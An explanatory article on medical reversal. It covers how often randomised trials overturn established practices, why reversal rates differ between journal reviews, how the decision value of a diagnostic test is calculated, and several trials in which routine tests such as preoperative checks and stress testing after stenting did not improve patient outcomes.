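# Medical reversal and the slow abandonment of tests shown to lack utility

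## What medical reversal is and when a test is useful

Medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that a medical practice already in use is no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The lesser standard may be an older treatment, a cheaper one or none at all. A randomised trial assigns patients to one form of care or another by chance, so a difference between the groups should come from the care rather than from the kind of patient who received it. In one well-known case, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs such as encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would reduce sudden deaths. A placebo-controlled trial published in 1991 showed that the drugs did harm. Reversals are not rare. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 of them and describes doctors as slow to abandon such practices.

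Tests are open to reversal too. A trial can compare patients who get a routine scan or blood count with patients who do not. But a test doesn't treat the disease. With few exceptions, it helps a patient only through what somebody does with the result, so even an accurate test can be useless.

### Reversed, replaced or never tested

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, sorted ten years of articles from one journal by whether the practice studied was new or established and by how well it performed. A new practice that beats standard care is a replacement, and one that does not goes "back to the drawing board". A trial reaffirms an established practice that beats a lesser standard and reverses one that does not.

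When a better treatment replaces an older one, the older one may still have worked. Tenecteplase replaced alteplase as a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks because it was better, but patients who had received alteplase had still benefited. A medical reversal shows that earlier patients gained nothing from the practice and that some were harmed. UChicago Medicine's *Forward motion*, an article about a book on the subject by Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, quotes a description of reversal: "the practice never worked. We were wrong all along."

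Other practices lack good evidence in either direction. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, consider these more common than contradicted ones. They cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence) in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions, and another in which 48% of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. An untested practice may work well, so the sensible response is to test it. Once a good trial has contradicted a practice, the burden of proof shifts to its defenders. Prasad and Ioannidis would bring the practice back only if new evidence used outcomes and comparison groups at least as rigorous as those in that trial. Not everyone accepts this shift. After two trials failed to show that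 routine gowns and gloves reduce the spread of resistant bacteria in hospitals, some commentators argued that the practice should end only if it was proven harmful.

The definition is partly open to dispute. The review of three journals counted a practice as established if doctors used it regularly outside research, even if few did. It counted a trial as negative if the practice missed the trial's main goal or failed to show statistical superiority on an outcome such as death or quality of life. Failing to detect a benefit is weaker evidence against a practice than showing that there is none, especially when the trial is small.

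Reversed practices are one part of low-value care, which means tests or treatments whose expected benefit to the patient is nil or too small to justify their harm and cost. *Using theories and frameworks to understand how to reduce low-value healthcare* (Parker, Shahid and colleagues, 2022) includes any care that evidence shows to be ineffective, harmful or unnecessary, in any healthcare setting. A test can be of low value even if no trial has evaluated it, for instance when it repeats one done the week before. A test can also be of low value for most patients but worth having for a few, which makes low-value care harder to control than a list of bad drugs.

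### Accuracy and clinical utility

A test's accuracy is how well it separates people with a condition from people without it. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. To measure both, researchers give the test and the best available reference test to the same series of patients and count how often the two agree. Such studies are simple and fairly cheap, as *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* points out, but they do not follow what happens to the patients.

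A test has clinical utility if using it leaves patients better off than not using it. *Beyond Diagnostic Accuracy* (2012) compares using the test with the best current alternative, which may be another test or no test at all. The US Food and Drug Administration does not require proof of clinical utility before it clears or approves a test, according to *Translation of proteomic biomarkers into FDA approved cancer diagnostics*, though insurers increasingly ask for it before they pay. An accurate test can therefore reach the market before anyone has checked whether it helps patients.

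Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, trace the steps from a test to its effect on patients. Someone performs the test, a doctor combines the result with other evidence to make a diagnosis, and the diagnosis leads to a treatment, which has to work. Every step succeeded in one trial, where a fluorescent technique for examining the bladder revealed more early cancers than ordinary white light, surgeons treated them, and fewer came back. In another trial, PET scans correctly identified lung cancer patients whose disease had spread too far for surgery to help, but surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding by their usual operation, and just as many patients had their chests opened. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that even a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients if no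 effective treatment exists.

### When no result can change the decision

A calculation can sometimes show whether a test is useful before any trial is run. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 patients have a disease, a test for it has a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, and doctors treat only when the chance of disease exceeds 30%. The test is positive for 75 of the 100 patients with the disease and 225 of the 900 without it, so a patient who tests positive has a 25% chance of disease (75 of 300). The test misses the other 25 patients with the disease, so a patient who tests negative has a 3.6% chance (25 of 700). Both figures are below 30%, so the doctors treat nobody, as they would have done without the test.

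A sensitivity of 75% is modest, but much better tests fail in the same way when the disease is rarer. The test with 75% sensitivity becomes useful in patients at higher risk. Every row below uses a treatment threshold of 30%.

| Chance of disease before the test | Sensitivity and specificity | Chance after a positive | Chance after a negative | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 28% | 0.1% | Treat nobody |
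| 10% | 75% | 25% | 3.6% | Treat nobody |
| 20% | 75% | 43% | 7.7% | Treat the positives |
| 60% | 75% | 82% | 33% | Treat everybody |

The threshold is the chance of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected outcome. It comes from a model by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which *The threshold model revisited* restates. If b is the gain from treating an ill patient, l is the loss from treating a healthy one, and p is the chance of disease, then treatment is worthwhile when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × l. This happens when p is above l / (l + b). For example, a gain of 7 units and a loss of 3 give a threshold of 30%.

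The general rule is that a test's decision value equals the expected outcome when acting on its result minus the expected outcome of the best action without it. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, trace this way of valuing tests to work by Gould in 1975. For patients below the threshold, whom doctors would otherwise leave untreated, the value of treating everyone who tests positive is

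p × sensitivity × b − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × l

At a 10% chance of disease this comes to 0.525 − 0.675, or −0.15 units per patient. A doctor who treated every patient with a positive result would therefore do worse than one who never ordered the test, while a doctor who ignored the results would lose only the cost of the test. At a 20% chance the same calculation gives a gain of 0.45. By Böttcher and Felder's formulas, if the 75% test were free and harmless, it would be worth doing for patients with a chance of disease between 12.5% and about 56%. If its cost and harms together were equivalent to 0.3 units, the range would shrink to between 17.5% and about 49%.

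Allenbrand (2026), of the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, proves in *DECIDE-Lab* that a test has positive decision value only if at least one possible result changes the best action. The proof uses the fact that the chances of disease after each result, weighted by how often that result occurs, average to the chance before the test. In the paper's example, 30% of patients have a 25% chance of disease after the test and 70% have a 3.6% chance, which averages to the original 10%. So if the same action is best after every result, testing doesn't change the expected outcome, and the test's cost makes its net value negative.

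The rule is hard to dispute, but people can disagree about the numbers that go into it. With a treatment threshold of 20% instead of 30%, the positive result in the first example would change the decision, and the test would have some value. A doctor who defends a test is often assuming a lower threshold or a higher risk for the patient, and may be right. The calculation also assumes that doctors act on test results, which the surgeons in the PET trial did not. Even when a test changes treatment, patients may not do better. *Systematic review of the effects of care* cites an analysis of many trials of tests in which the effects on further tests and treatments did not correlate with the effects on patients. So although the calculation is enough to show that a test isn't useful, showing that a test is useful also requires evidence about patients.

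### Reassurance and prognosis

Decision value leaves out benefits that do not depend on treatment. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* discusses a "value of knowing", because people may want a prediction even when no treatment follows from it. *Value of a Genetic Diagnosis* collects definitions of clinical utility, some of which include any outcome that matters to individuals and families. These benefits are legitimate if they occur, but unless someone measures them, such a broad definition can be used to justify any test.

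Researchers can fairly easily check whether a test reassures people by randomising those at low risk to testing or no testing, then later asking how worried they are. I.M. Matters (2013) reported a meta-analysis that pooled results from 14 such trials with 3,828 patients. The odds of worrying about illness were 0.87 times as high with testing as without, but this estimate came from only three trials. Its margin of error ran from 0.55 to 1.39, so testing could have reduced worry or increased it by a fair amount. The estimate for lasting symptoms, from ten trials, was much more precise. The odds were 0.99 times as high with testing, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.15. Testing can also make patients feel worse. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial in which patients with low back pain reported more pain and poorer health after an X-ray than after a consultation alone, perhaps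 because harmless abnormalities on the film gave them a reason to feel ill.

Some evidence does suggest that a negative result reassures people. In *Psychological impact of lung cancer screening using a novel antibody blood test*, people who tested negative had about half the odds of frequent worry about lung cancer at three months, compared with people who had no test. But that comparison leaves out everyone who tested positive, so it doesn't show whether offering the test reassures people overall, once those it alarms are counted.

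The evidence for prognostic tests is mostly about what patients want. *Genetic Landscape and Emerging Therapies in Uveal Melanoma* reports that 97% of 99 patients with an eye cancer wanted to know their outlook, even though they had been told it would not alter their care. They wanted to plan for the future. A stricter study would randomise willing patients to learn their result now or later, then compare the two groups' distress and check whether the informed patients had made any of the plans they spoke of.

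### De-adoption and de-implementation

De-adoption is a fall in the use of a practice after it proves to be of low value, whatever the cause. De-implementation is a deliberate effort to cause that fall. Either can happen without the other, and *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) lists examples of both. In six studies, use of hormone therapy after the menopause dropped following trials that showed harm, although no programme had set out to reduce it. But when NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, sent reminders of its "do not do" advice on certain caesarean sections and fertility procedures, practice did not measurably change.

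Niven and colleagues searched the literature from 1990 to early 2014 and kept 109 publications, which between them used 43 different terms for giving up a practice. They divide the process into four phases:

1. identify which practices are of low value;
2. facilitate de-adoption by reducing their use;
3. evaluate the outcome of that effort;
4. sustain the fall, so that use does not creep back.

Research has covered these phases very unevenly. About half of the publications dealt with identifying practices and about half with evaluating outcomes (some did both), but only two discussed how to sustain a reduction in use.

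Use of the practice fell in all 13 studies of an active intervention and in 23 of the 26 studies in which evidence was left to spread by itself, though journals may be less inclined to publish failures. Nine of the 13 interventions took a drug off the market, which is seldom an option for a chest X-ray or a blood count. The pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that measures pressures near the heart, was the only practice in these studies that was not a treatment, so the review provides little evidence about how readily doctors give up a test.

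### What each kind of study can show

A test-treatment trial randomises patients to different testing strategies, tracks the care that results and measures how the patients fare, so it provides the most direct evidence of clinical utility. It often needs far more patients than a drug trial. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues warn that readers too often take a finding of no effect as proof that a test is useless, when the trial may have been too small or the doctors may have ignored the test results. A decision model estimates the same outcome by combining separate figures for accuracy and treatment effect, so its estimate is only as reliable as those figures. A systematic review gathers every study that meets stated criteria, which guards against selective choice of studies but cannot correct flaws that the studies share.

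Other designs track whether doctors change their practice. A before-and-after study compares test use before and after an event, but cannot separate the event's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. An interrupted time series compares use after the event with what the earlier trend predicted, which avoids mistaking a decline already under way for an effect. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group, and supports a causal claim if the two would otherwise have changed in parallel. A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole clinics or hospitals to a programme or to usual practice, and gives the best evidence of whether the programme itself reduces testing. Interviews and surveys record clinicians' stated reasons for ordering tests, but not how many tests each reason accounts for.

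## How often established practices fail when they are tested

Early evidence on this question came from research claims rather than from practices in use. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined studies published in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Forty-five of them reported that a treatment or preventive measure worked. Ioannidis compared each with later research that was better controlled or of similar or larger size. The later studies contradicted seven of the 45 claims, found a much smaller, briefer or narrower benefit for another seven, and replicated 20. The remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged. Later research had therefore contradicted or scaled back 31% of all the claims, and 41% of the 34 that had been properly retested.

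Later work contradicted or weakened five of the six claims from studies without randomisation, compared with nine of the 39 from randomised trials. Those nine trials had a median of 624 patients, while the trials that held up or went unchallenged had a median of 2,165. In one case, a trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody could almost halve deaths from a severe bacterial infection. A trial more than ten times as large then found slightly more deaths with the antibody, a difference that chance could explain. Ioannidis warned that the later study isn't always right, since it may have enrolled different patients. A contradicted claim is a medical reversal only if doctors had already adopted the practice, as they had with hormone therapy after the menopause.

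### Counting reversals in whole runs of journals

Prasad and colleagues read all 2,044 original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 1,344 that concerned a medical practice. Of these, 981 examined a new practice and 363 an established one. Among the 363 articles on established practices, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. Ipaktchian (2012), in an interview with Ioannidis, mentions a smaller set of 35 trials from 2009 in which a little under half of the established practices failed to deliver their stated benefit.

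In the same journal, 77% of new practices beat the standard of care, about twice the success rate of established ones. The gap probably arises because researchers test an old practice when they have begun to doubt it, and because a new treatment gets into a leading journal mostly when it succeeds.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the 396 reversals mentioned earlier. It covered *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, picking up where the earlier count had stopped. The 7,036 original articles included 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. Of these, 1,373 tested new practices, and in another 1,229 an established practice succeeded or the result was unclear. The remaining 415 were apparent reversals. The researchers then looked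 for a systematic review of each practice and dropped the 19 cases that a review refuted.

For *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, two people coded each trial separately, a third settled disagreements, and four physicians checked the final list. If a trial compared two established practices, the more expensive one had to do better to pass. If a trial was designed only to show that a practice was no worse than an alternative, meeting that goal counted as success. A mixed result, such as longer survival after a stroke without better functioning, counted as inconclusive.

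Two later reviews applied the method to single specialties. In *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021) found 68 apparent reversals among 1,542 randomised trials published in three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Systematic reviews refuted four of these. The remaining 64 practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the trial, and one for 50 years. In *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Yopes, Mozeika and colleagues (2021) found 67 apparent reversals in six journals from 2015 to 2019, checked them against reviews and kept 52.

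| Review | Trials counted | Trials of established practices | Reversals | Share of all trials | Share of trials of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 (articles of any design) | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |
| Yopes and colleagues | 460 | 212 | 52 | 11% | 25% |

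### Why the share fell from 40% to 24%

The last two columns of the table show that reversals made up a slightly larger share of all trials in the 2019 study than in the 2013 one, but a much smaller share of trials of established practices. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe their result using the first comparison. The second is the relevant one, because a trial of a new drug cannot reverse anything. The wrong denominator can mislead, as in the cancer review, where Haslam and colleagues took their figure of 4% as a sign that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, although two-thirds of the trials counted tested new practices.

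About half of the gap between 40% and 24% comes from a fall in the share of original articles that were reversals, from 7.1% in the 2013 study to 5.6% in the 2019 study. The share rose to 8.6% in the *New England Journal* but was lower in *JAMA* (5.3%) and the *Lancet* (4.3%).

The other half comes from the denominator. Trials of established practices made up 18% of all articles in the first study and 23% in the second. Had that share stayed at 18%, the reversal rate would have been about 32%. *JAMA* and the *Lancet* may publish more trials of older practices, or the coders may have applied the word "established" more broadly the second time. The published totals fit either explanation. The check against systematic reviews explains almost nothing, since without it the 2019 share would have been 25%.

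*Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, reports a much lower rate. It compared the findings of 408 trials from 2002 to 2005 with a clinical reference work in 2019, and only 35 findings (9%) had been overturned. In 17 of those, a treatment that had looked useless turned out to work. The trials had already passed a screen for sound methods and for outcomes that matter to patients, whereas Prasad's group studied practices that doctors had often adopted without good evidence. Ruchon and colleagues also counted a finding as stable if nobody had tested it again. Their result is encouraging for practices that start from a good trial, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the 24% and 40% figures.

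### Whether a failed trial means a useless practice

Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect, so even a well-planned trial has a 20% chance of missing a real benefit of that size. If all 1,644 trials of established practices in the 2019 study had been planned this way, and every practice had worked as expected, about 329 trials would still have missed the benefit. That is not far below the 415 apparent reversals.

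Some entries on the list look weak. One rests on a trial in which 16 older people took the sleeping pill zopiclone and 12 took a placebo. In another, 9.4% of pregnant smokers quit with nicotine patches and 7.6% with placebo patches. The margin of error ran from 18% lower odds of quitting to 96% higher odds, so the trial could have missed a large benefit. Other entries rest on much stronger evidence. Among about 2,500 stroke patients, those who wore compression stockings developed blood clots in the leg about as often as those who did not (10% against 10.5%), and they had more adverse events.

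Systematic reviews offer a partial check, because they can pool several trials and so are less likely to miss a real benefit. They confirmed 209 of the 415 reversals and refuted 19. If most of the reversals had been false alarms, the reviews should have refuted many more, so this is fairly strong evidence that most of those with a clear verdict are real. However, a confirming review had to include the original trial, so it was not fully independent of it. For the other 187 reversals, the review was inconclusive (109) or did not exist (78). Counting only the confirmed reversals cuts the share from 24% to 13%. The true figure for these trials probably lies between the two, since some of the unconfirmed reversals must be real.

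Reviews refuted apparent reversals more often in gastroenterology (15 of 67). In oncology, reviews confirmed 20 of the final 64, and 41 had no review.

Peer reviewers of the 2019 study, whose comments the journal published along with the replies, asked whether the researchers had judged the quality of each trial, for instance its blinding. Herrera-Perez and colleagues answered that they had left this to the systematic reviews, and that 147 of the 209 confirmations came from Cochrane, whose methods are well regarded. This answer is reasonable for the confirmed reversals, but it doesn't address the quality of the trials behind the 78 reversals that no review covered.

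The reviewers argued that an inconclusive trial should return the burden of proof to a practice's supporters. By that standard, the share of established practices in the 2013 study that failed rises from 40% to 62%. Which figure is better depends on whether an established practice should stay in use until a trial contradicts it, or only if a trial supports it.

### What counts as an established practice

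The reviewers also suspected that the definition of an established practice was too loose, and asked for evidence that guidelines had recommended each practice or that many doctors had used it. The researchers called this a fair point. They had required either a guideline or proof of use outside research, and said that measuring actual use would mean searching records of care for every practice. They defended including rarely used practices, arguing that even occasional use is hard to stop once it has begun.

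Yopes and colleagues used a stricter definition, which required common clinical use in the United States, and still found a rate of 25%. This suggests that the broad definition alone does not explain the 2019 result, though the two studies also differ in field and journals. The stricter definition did not exclude odd entries. One of the gastroenterology reversals is a trial that found bowel surgery to be a cost-effective alternative to the drug infliximab for Crohn's disease, which is little evidence that either treatment fails.

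The 396 are also trials rather than distinct practices. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail are separate trials of the same operation, heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine.

### Why the share does not apply to all of medicine

*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* limits the 2013 study's 40% figure to the subset of trials that rigorously test standard care. The study cannot support the claim in Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. Steven Novella, a neurologist writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that it reviewed published studies, not medical practice, and that researchers who test a practice probably doubt it already.

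The reversal rate among tested practices can be much higher than the share of all practices that are useless. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 practices are useless. Researchers test half of these, because many have raised doubts, but only a tenth of the 900 that work. Even if every trial gives the correct result, 50 of the 140 tested practices, or 36%, will be reversed, though only 10% of all practices are useless.

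*Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* uses the 40% figure more carefully, as a sign of how often the true effects of treatments would surprise doctors, but the same problem applies. The reversals show that doctors can widely adopt a practice and be wrong about it. However, researchers singled out the tested practices for trials, so the results are a poor guide to how often doctors are wrong about the rest.

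Publication could bias the share in either direction. Novella suggests that prominent journals may prefer reversals, which make news, to trials that confirm what everyone believed. In *Fortune of Reversals*, an editorial on the gastroenterology count, Sonnenberg and Bakis (2021) stress a general bias against publishing negative results, which would hide reversals. In the cancer journals, 46% of the trials of new practices were negative, against 14% of the trials of established ones, by subtraction from the published totals. In the *New England Journal* from 2001 to 2010, the corresponding figures were 17% and 40%. These opposite patterns probably reflect which trials researchers run and editors accept more than how well old and new treatments work.

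Funding also affects which practices get tested. Industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals, while 64% had only non-industry funding. A company has little to gain from testing a product that already sells, so many such trials depend on public or charitable money.

Untested practices could be better or worse than those in the counts, and guidelines do not settle which. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that guidelines seldom reverse a recommendation, but it offers two unflattering reasons: most of the recommendations rest on weak evidence that trials may rarely test, and specialist societies are slow to accept evidence against their existing practices.

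A count of trials also does not measure how often doctors use each practice. Surgery for torn knee cartilage, performed more than 465,000 times a year in the United States by one estimate, counts as one reversal, as does a chest compression machine for cardiac arrest. Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite an estimate by Schwartz and colleagues that accounts for use, but only for 26 low-value services for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. At least a quarter of those patients received one or more of the services in 2008–2009, at a cost of between 0.6% and 2.7% of spending in the relevant parts of the programme. The full cost of low-value care must be higher, since the list was short. Yopes and colleagues suggest that reversed practices cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but this is little more than a guess, because they reason from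 the number of reversals without data on how often doctors use each practice.

### Tests among the reversals

Tests account for only 18 of the 512 reversals on these lists, or 3.5%. The 2019 study classed nine of its 396 reversals as screening tests and six as diagnostic instruments. The cancer review lists one screening test and the gastroenterology review lists two. A few more tests may be counted under other categories. The pulmonary artery catheter, for example, is on the 2019 list and could equally be classed as a device, a procedure or a diagnostic instrument.

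The 15 reversed tests don't show how often tests fail, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues sorted their reversals by type of practice but did not sort the 1,644 trials. The failure rate would be half if 30 of those trials had evaluated tests, and a tenth if 150 had. A number as low as 30 is plausible, since trials of tests are often very large and the US regulator does not require them. The evidence behind the individual reversals is also uneven. The one for yearly mammograms from about age 40 rests on a trial of 160,921 women, whose margin of error still ran from a 34% fall in breast cancer deaths to a 4% rise.

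## Trials in which routine tests did not help patients

In a trial of a test's clinical utility, researchers randomise patients to have the test or not, then compare the two groups' health. An accuracy study has no untested group to compare against, so it cannot show whether testing improves patients' health.

Such trials often need to be very large because, apart from providing reassurance, a test can help only the patients whose care it changes. Suppose a test leads to treatment for one patient in 20, and the treatment cuts those patients' risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10%. A trial of the treatment alone would need about 200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Averaged over everyone tested, though, the benefit is only half a percentage point. If 5% of untested patients had a heart attack, a trial of the test would need about 28,000 patients in each group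 for the same chance of detecting the benefit.

### Results that changed few decisions

People who need cataract surgery, which replaces a clouded lens in the eye, are mostly old and often have other illnesses. Doctors therefore ordered routine tests beforehand to catch unknown problems that might make the operation risky. In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomised 19,557 operations on 18,189 patients at nine centres. Patients had an electrocardiogram, a blood count and blood tests for salts, kidney function and glucose before half of the operations, and no routine tests before the other half. Both groups gave a medical history and had a physical examination.

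The researchers recorded medical complications on the day of surgery and for a week afterwards. The rate was 31.3 per 1,000 operations in both groups. With testing, complications were slightly more common during surgery (19.7 against 19.2 per 1,000) and slightly less common afterwards (12.1 against 12.6), but chance could easily explain both differences. The most common complications were high blood pressure and abnormal heart rhythms that needed treatment.

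The tests probably failed to help because they changed few decisions. AHRQ's *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, a summary from the US government agency that sponsored the trial, reports that the researchers looked for signs that doctors had cancelled or postponed operations because of the results and found none. By the decision-value rule, a test that never changes the best action has no value. The results may have led to smaller changes in care, but any such changes did not reduce complications. AHRQ estimated that the tests cost Medicare $150 million a year.

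Screening for silent coronary disease had a more promising rationale. Diabetes raises the risk of narrowed heart arteries, which may cause no symptoms until a heart attack. *Cardiac outcomes after screening for asymptomatic coronary artery disease* (2009) reports the DIAD trial, which randomised 1,123 people with type 2 diabetes and no heart symptoms to screening or no screening. Screening was a scan that uses a radioactive tracer to show how well blood reaches the heart muscle under stress. Over an average of 4.8 years, 15 people in the screened group (2.7%) and 17 in the unscreened group (3.0%) had a heart attack or died of heart disease.

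The scan did identify people at higher risk. Among the 33 with moderate or large defects in blood flow, 2.4% a year had a heart attack or died of cardiac causes, compared with 0.4% a year among those with normal scans or small defects. But only about four of the 33 had such an event during the trial. The other 11 events in the screened group happened to people without such defects on a scan, so even a perfect treatment for those 33 would not have prevented most of the events.

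Screening also did little to change treatment. *Screening Strategies for Silent Myocardial Ischemia in Individuals With Diabetes*, a meta-analysis from 2026, points out that the trial left doctors free to decide what to do about an abnormal scan. Thirty-one screened and 44 unscreened people had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, and the use of preventive drugs rose equally in both groups. Frans Wackers, one of the investigators, had expected earlier detection to lead to more invasive treatment and better outcomes (I.M. Matters, *Cardiac care critical for diabetic patients*, 2009), but neither happened.

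### Results that changed behaviour for a while

People with diabetes who take insulin use home glucose readings to adjust their dose. Most people with type 2 diabetes don't take insulin, so they have no equally specific way to respond to a reading. Supporters of monitoring hope it will encourage these patients to eat better and exercise, and help doctors adjust their drugs sooner.

*Glucose Self-monitoring in Non–Insulin-Treated Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Young, Buse and colleagues, 2017) randomised 450 patients with type 2 diabetes who were not treated with insulin, at 15 practices in North Carolina. One group did not monitor their glucose, another tested once a day, and the third tested once a day with a meter that sent automatic messages about each reading. The main outcomes were quality of life and HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over about three months. HbA1c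 started at around 7.5% in every group. After a year it was 0.07 percentage points lower with monitoring than without (margin of error 0.26 lower to 0.12 higher). Monitoring did not improve quality of life, and the messages made no clear difference.

Monitoring did seem to help at first. At six months, HbA1c was 0.33 points lower in the monitoring groups, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. By 12 months the difference had almost disappeared. The six-month figure is less reliable than the 12-month one because it comes from whatever measurements the practices happened to make.

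Patients had also begun to test less. According to NEJM Journal Watch, about 90% tested daily at the start and 55% a year later. But the trial's final report, *Does Daily Self-Monitoring of Blood Sugar Levels Improve Blood Sugar Control*, found that the benefit had also faded among the patients who tested most consistently, so fatigue is not the whole explanation. Doctors received summaries of the readings with suggested treatments, but many said in focus groups that they often overlooked these because logging in and finding them took too long. Testing most likely failed because the results did not lead to lasting changes in care or habits.

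### Treatment that did not help

Stenting opens a narrowed heart artery and holds it open with a small mesh tube. Because arteries can narrow again, many doctors ordered routine stress tests, which show how the heart responds to exertion, even for patients who felt well. In *Routine Functional Testing or Standard Care in High-Risk Patients after PCI*, the POST-PCI Investigators (2022) randomised 1,706 patients to a stress test one year after stenting or to standard care, in which doctors ordered a stress test only for a clinical reason. All had at least one feature that raised their risk, such as diabetes or disease in several arteries.

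The main outcome was death, a heart attack or a hospital stay for unstable angina (chest pain that signals a possible heart attack). Within two years, 46 of the 849 patients in the routine testing group (5.5%) and 51 of the 857 in standard care (6.0%) had at least one of these events.

In this trial, doctors did act on the test results. During the second year, 8.2% of the routine testing group had an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart arteries, compared with 3.3% of the standard care group. In the routine testing group, 5.8% had another procedure to open an artery, compared with 2.4% in standard care, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Routine Functional Testing in Patients at High Risk After PCI* (2023).

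*Routine Surveillance Stress Testing in High-Risk Patient with Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, 2024), a doctoral thesis based on the trial, reports separately on the 1,180 patients whose original stenting was not for a heart attack or unstable angina. Over the two years, angiograms showed narrowed arteries in 52 of these patients in the routine testing group and 27 in standard care. Routine testing found more disease, and more patients had procedures to treat it (44 against 29). Angiograms that showed no such narrowing were about equally common (20 and 18), so false alarms do not explain the extra procedures. Yet 30 patients in the testing group and 28 in standard care died, had a heart attack or went to hospital with unstable angina. The extra treatment did not prevent these events, at least during the trial.

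### How much benefit a trial can miss

The margins of error in these trials are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95% of trials. Each interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The end that most favors testing shows how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

In DIAD, the rate of heart attacks and cardiac deaths was 12% lower with screening (hazard ratio 0.88). The confidence interval ran from 0.44 to 1.88, so the data are compatible with screening more than halving the rate or nearly doubling it. Since 3.0% of unscreened people had an event over nearly five years, those limits correspond to about 17 fewer or 26 more events per 1,000 people screened.

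DIAD's main result doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The largest benefit in the confidence interval would spare 17 in 1,000 people a heart attack or cardiac death, and many people would accept a scan for that. The better argument against a worthwhile benefit is that screening barely changed treatment, and that most events happened to people without serious defects on their scans.

The same reasoning gives a best and worst case for each trial:

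| Trial | With routine testing | Without | Largest benefit in the interval | Largest harm in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract surgery | 31.3 complications per 1,000 operations | 31.3 | 5 fewer | 5 more |
| DIAD | 27 events per 1,000 people in about five years | 30 | 17 fewer | 26 more |
| Home glucose monitoring | HbA1c of 7.50% after a year | 7.55% | 0.26 points lower | 0.12 points higher |
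| POST-PCI | 55 events per 1,000 patients in two years | 60 | 23 fewer | 20 more |

The cataract interval is a rough calculation from the published rates. The DIAD and POST-PCI figures come from applying each trial's hazard ratio interval to the event rate without testing. The glucose interval adjusts for differences between the groups at the start.

The cataract trial provides the firmest evidence of no important benefit, since testing could have prevented at most about five complications per 1,000 operations, many of them fairly minor. The glucose result is also fairly firm, because the confidence interval excludes a difference of 0.325 points, which Young and colleagues designed their trial to detect. The interval does not exclude a drop of 0.2 points, the average in earlier studies of simple monitoring, but Young and colleagues doubt that a drop of that size is clinically significant.

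POST-PCI could more easily have missed a benefit, partly because its two-year outcome includes a year before the routine test, when the test could not have helped anyone. Longer follow-up might show that the extra procedures eventually prevent some heart attacks, or that they cause harm.

### Which objections hold

The usual complaint about a null result is that too few patients had an event. This applies most to DIAD, which had 32 events, and less to POST-PCI, which had 97. Lee attributes the low rate in POST-PCI to careful stenting and good preventive treatment, including statins for almost 99% of patients. But a low event rate also limits how many patients testing could help. Even a programme that prevented every heart attack and cardiac death in DIAD would have spared only about 30 people per 1,000 over nearly five years.

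The cataract trial recorded about 600 complications, so the objection is weak there, except for the most serious outcomes. Sightsavers' *Routine preoperative medical testing for cataract surgery*, a summary of a systematic review, reports only three deaths in 21,531 operations across three trials. No trial of this size could show whether testing prevents deaths. The objection doesn't apply to the glucose trial, which measured HbA1c in nearly every patient rather than relying on rare events.

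Crossover is a more serious problem for the glucose trial. It occurs when patients in one group receive the care meant for the other, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a benefit. About 24% of the patients told not to monitor still tested at least a few times a month, while many in the monitoring groups stopped testing daily. The result was similar among patients who followed their instructions, but this is weaker evidence because they may differ from the rest. Three-quarters of the participants had already been monitoring before the trial, so the trial is better evidence about whether people can safely stop than about whether they should start.

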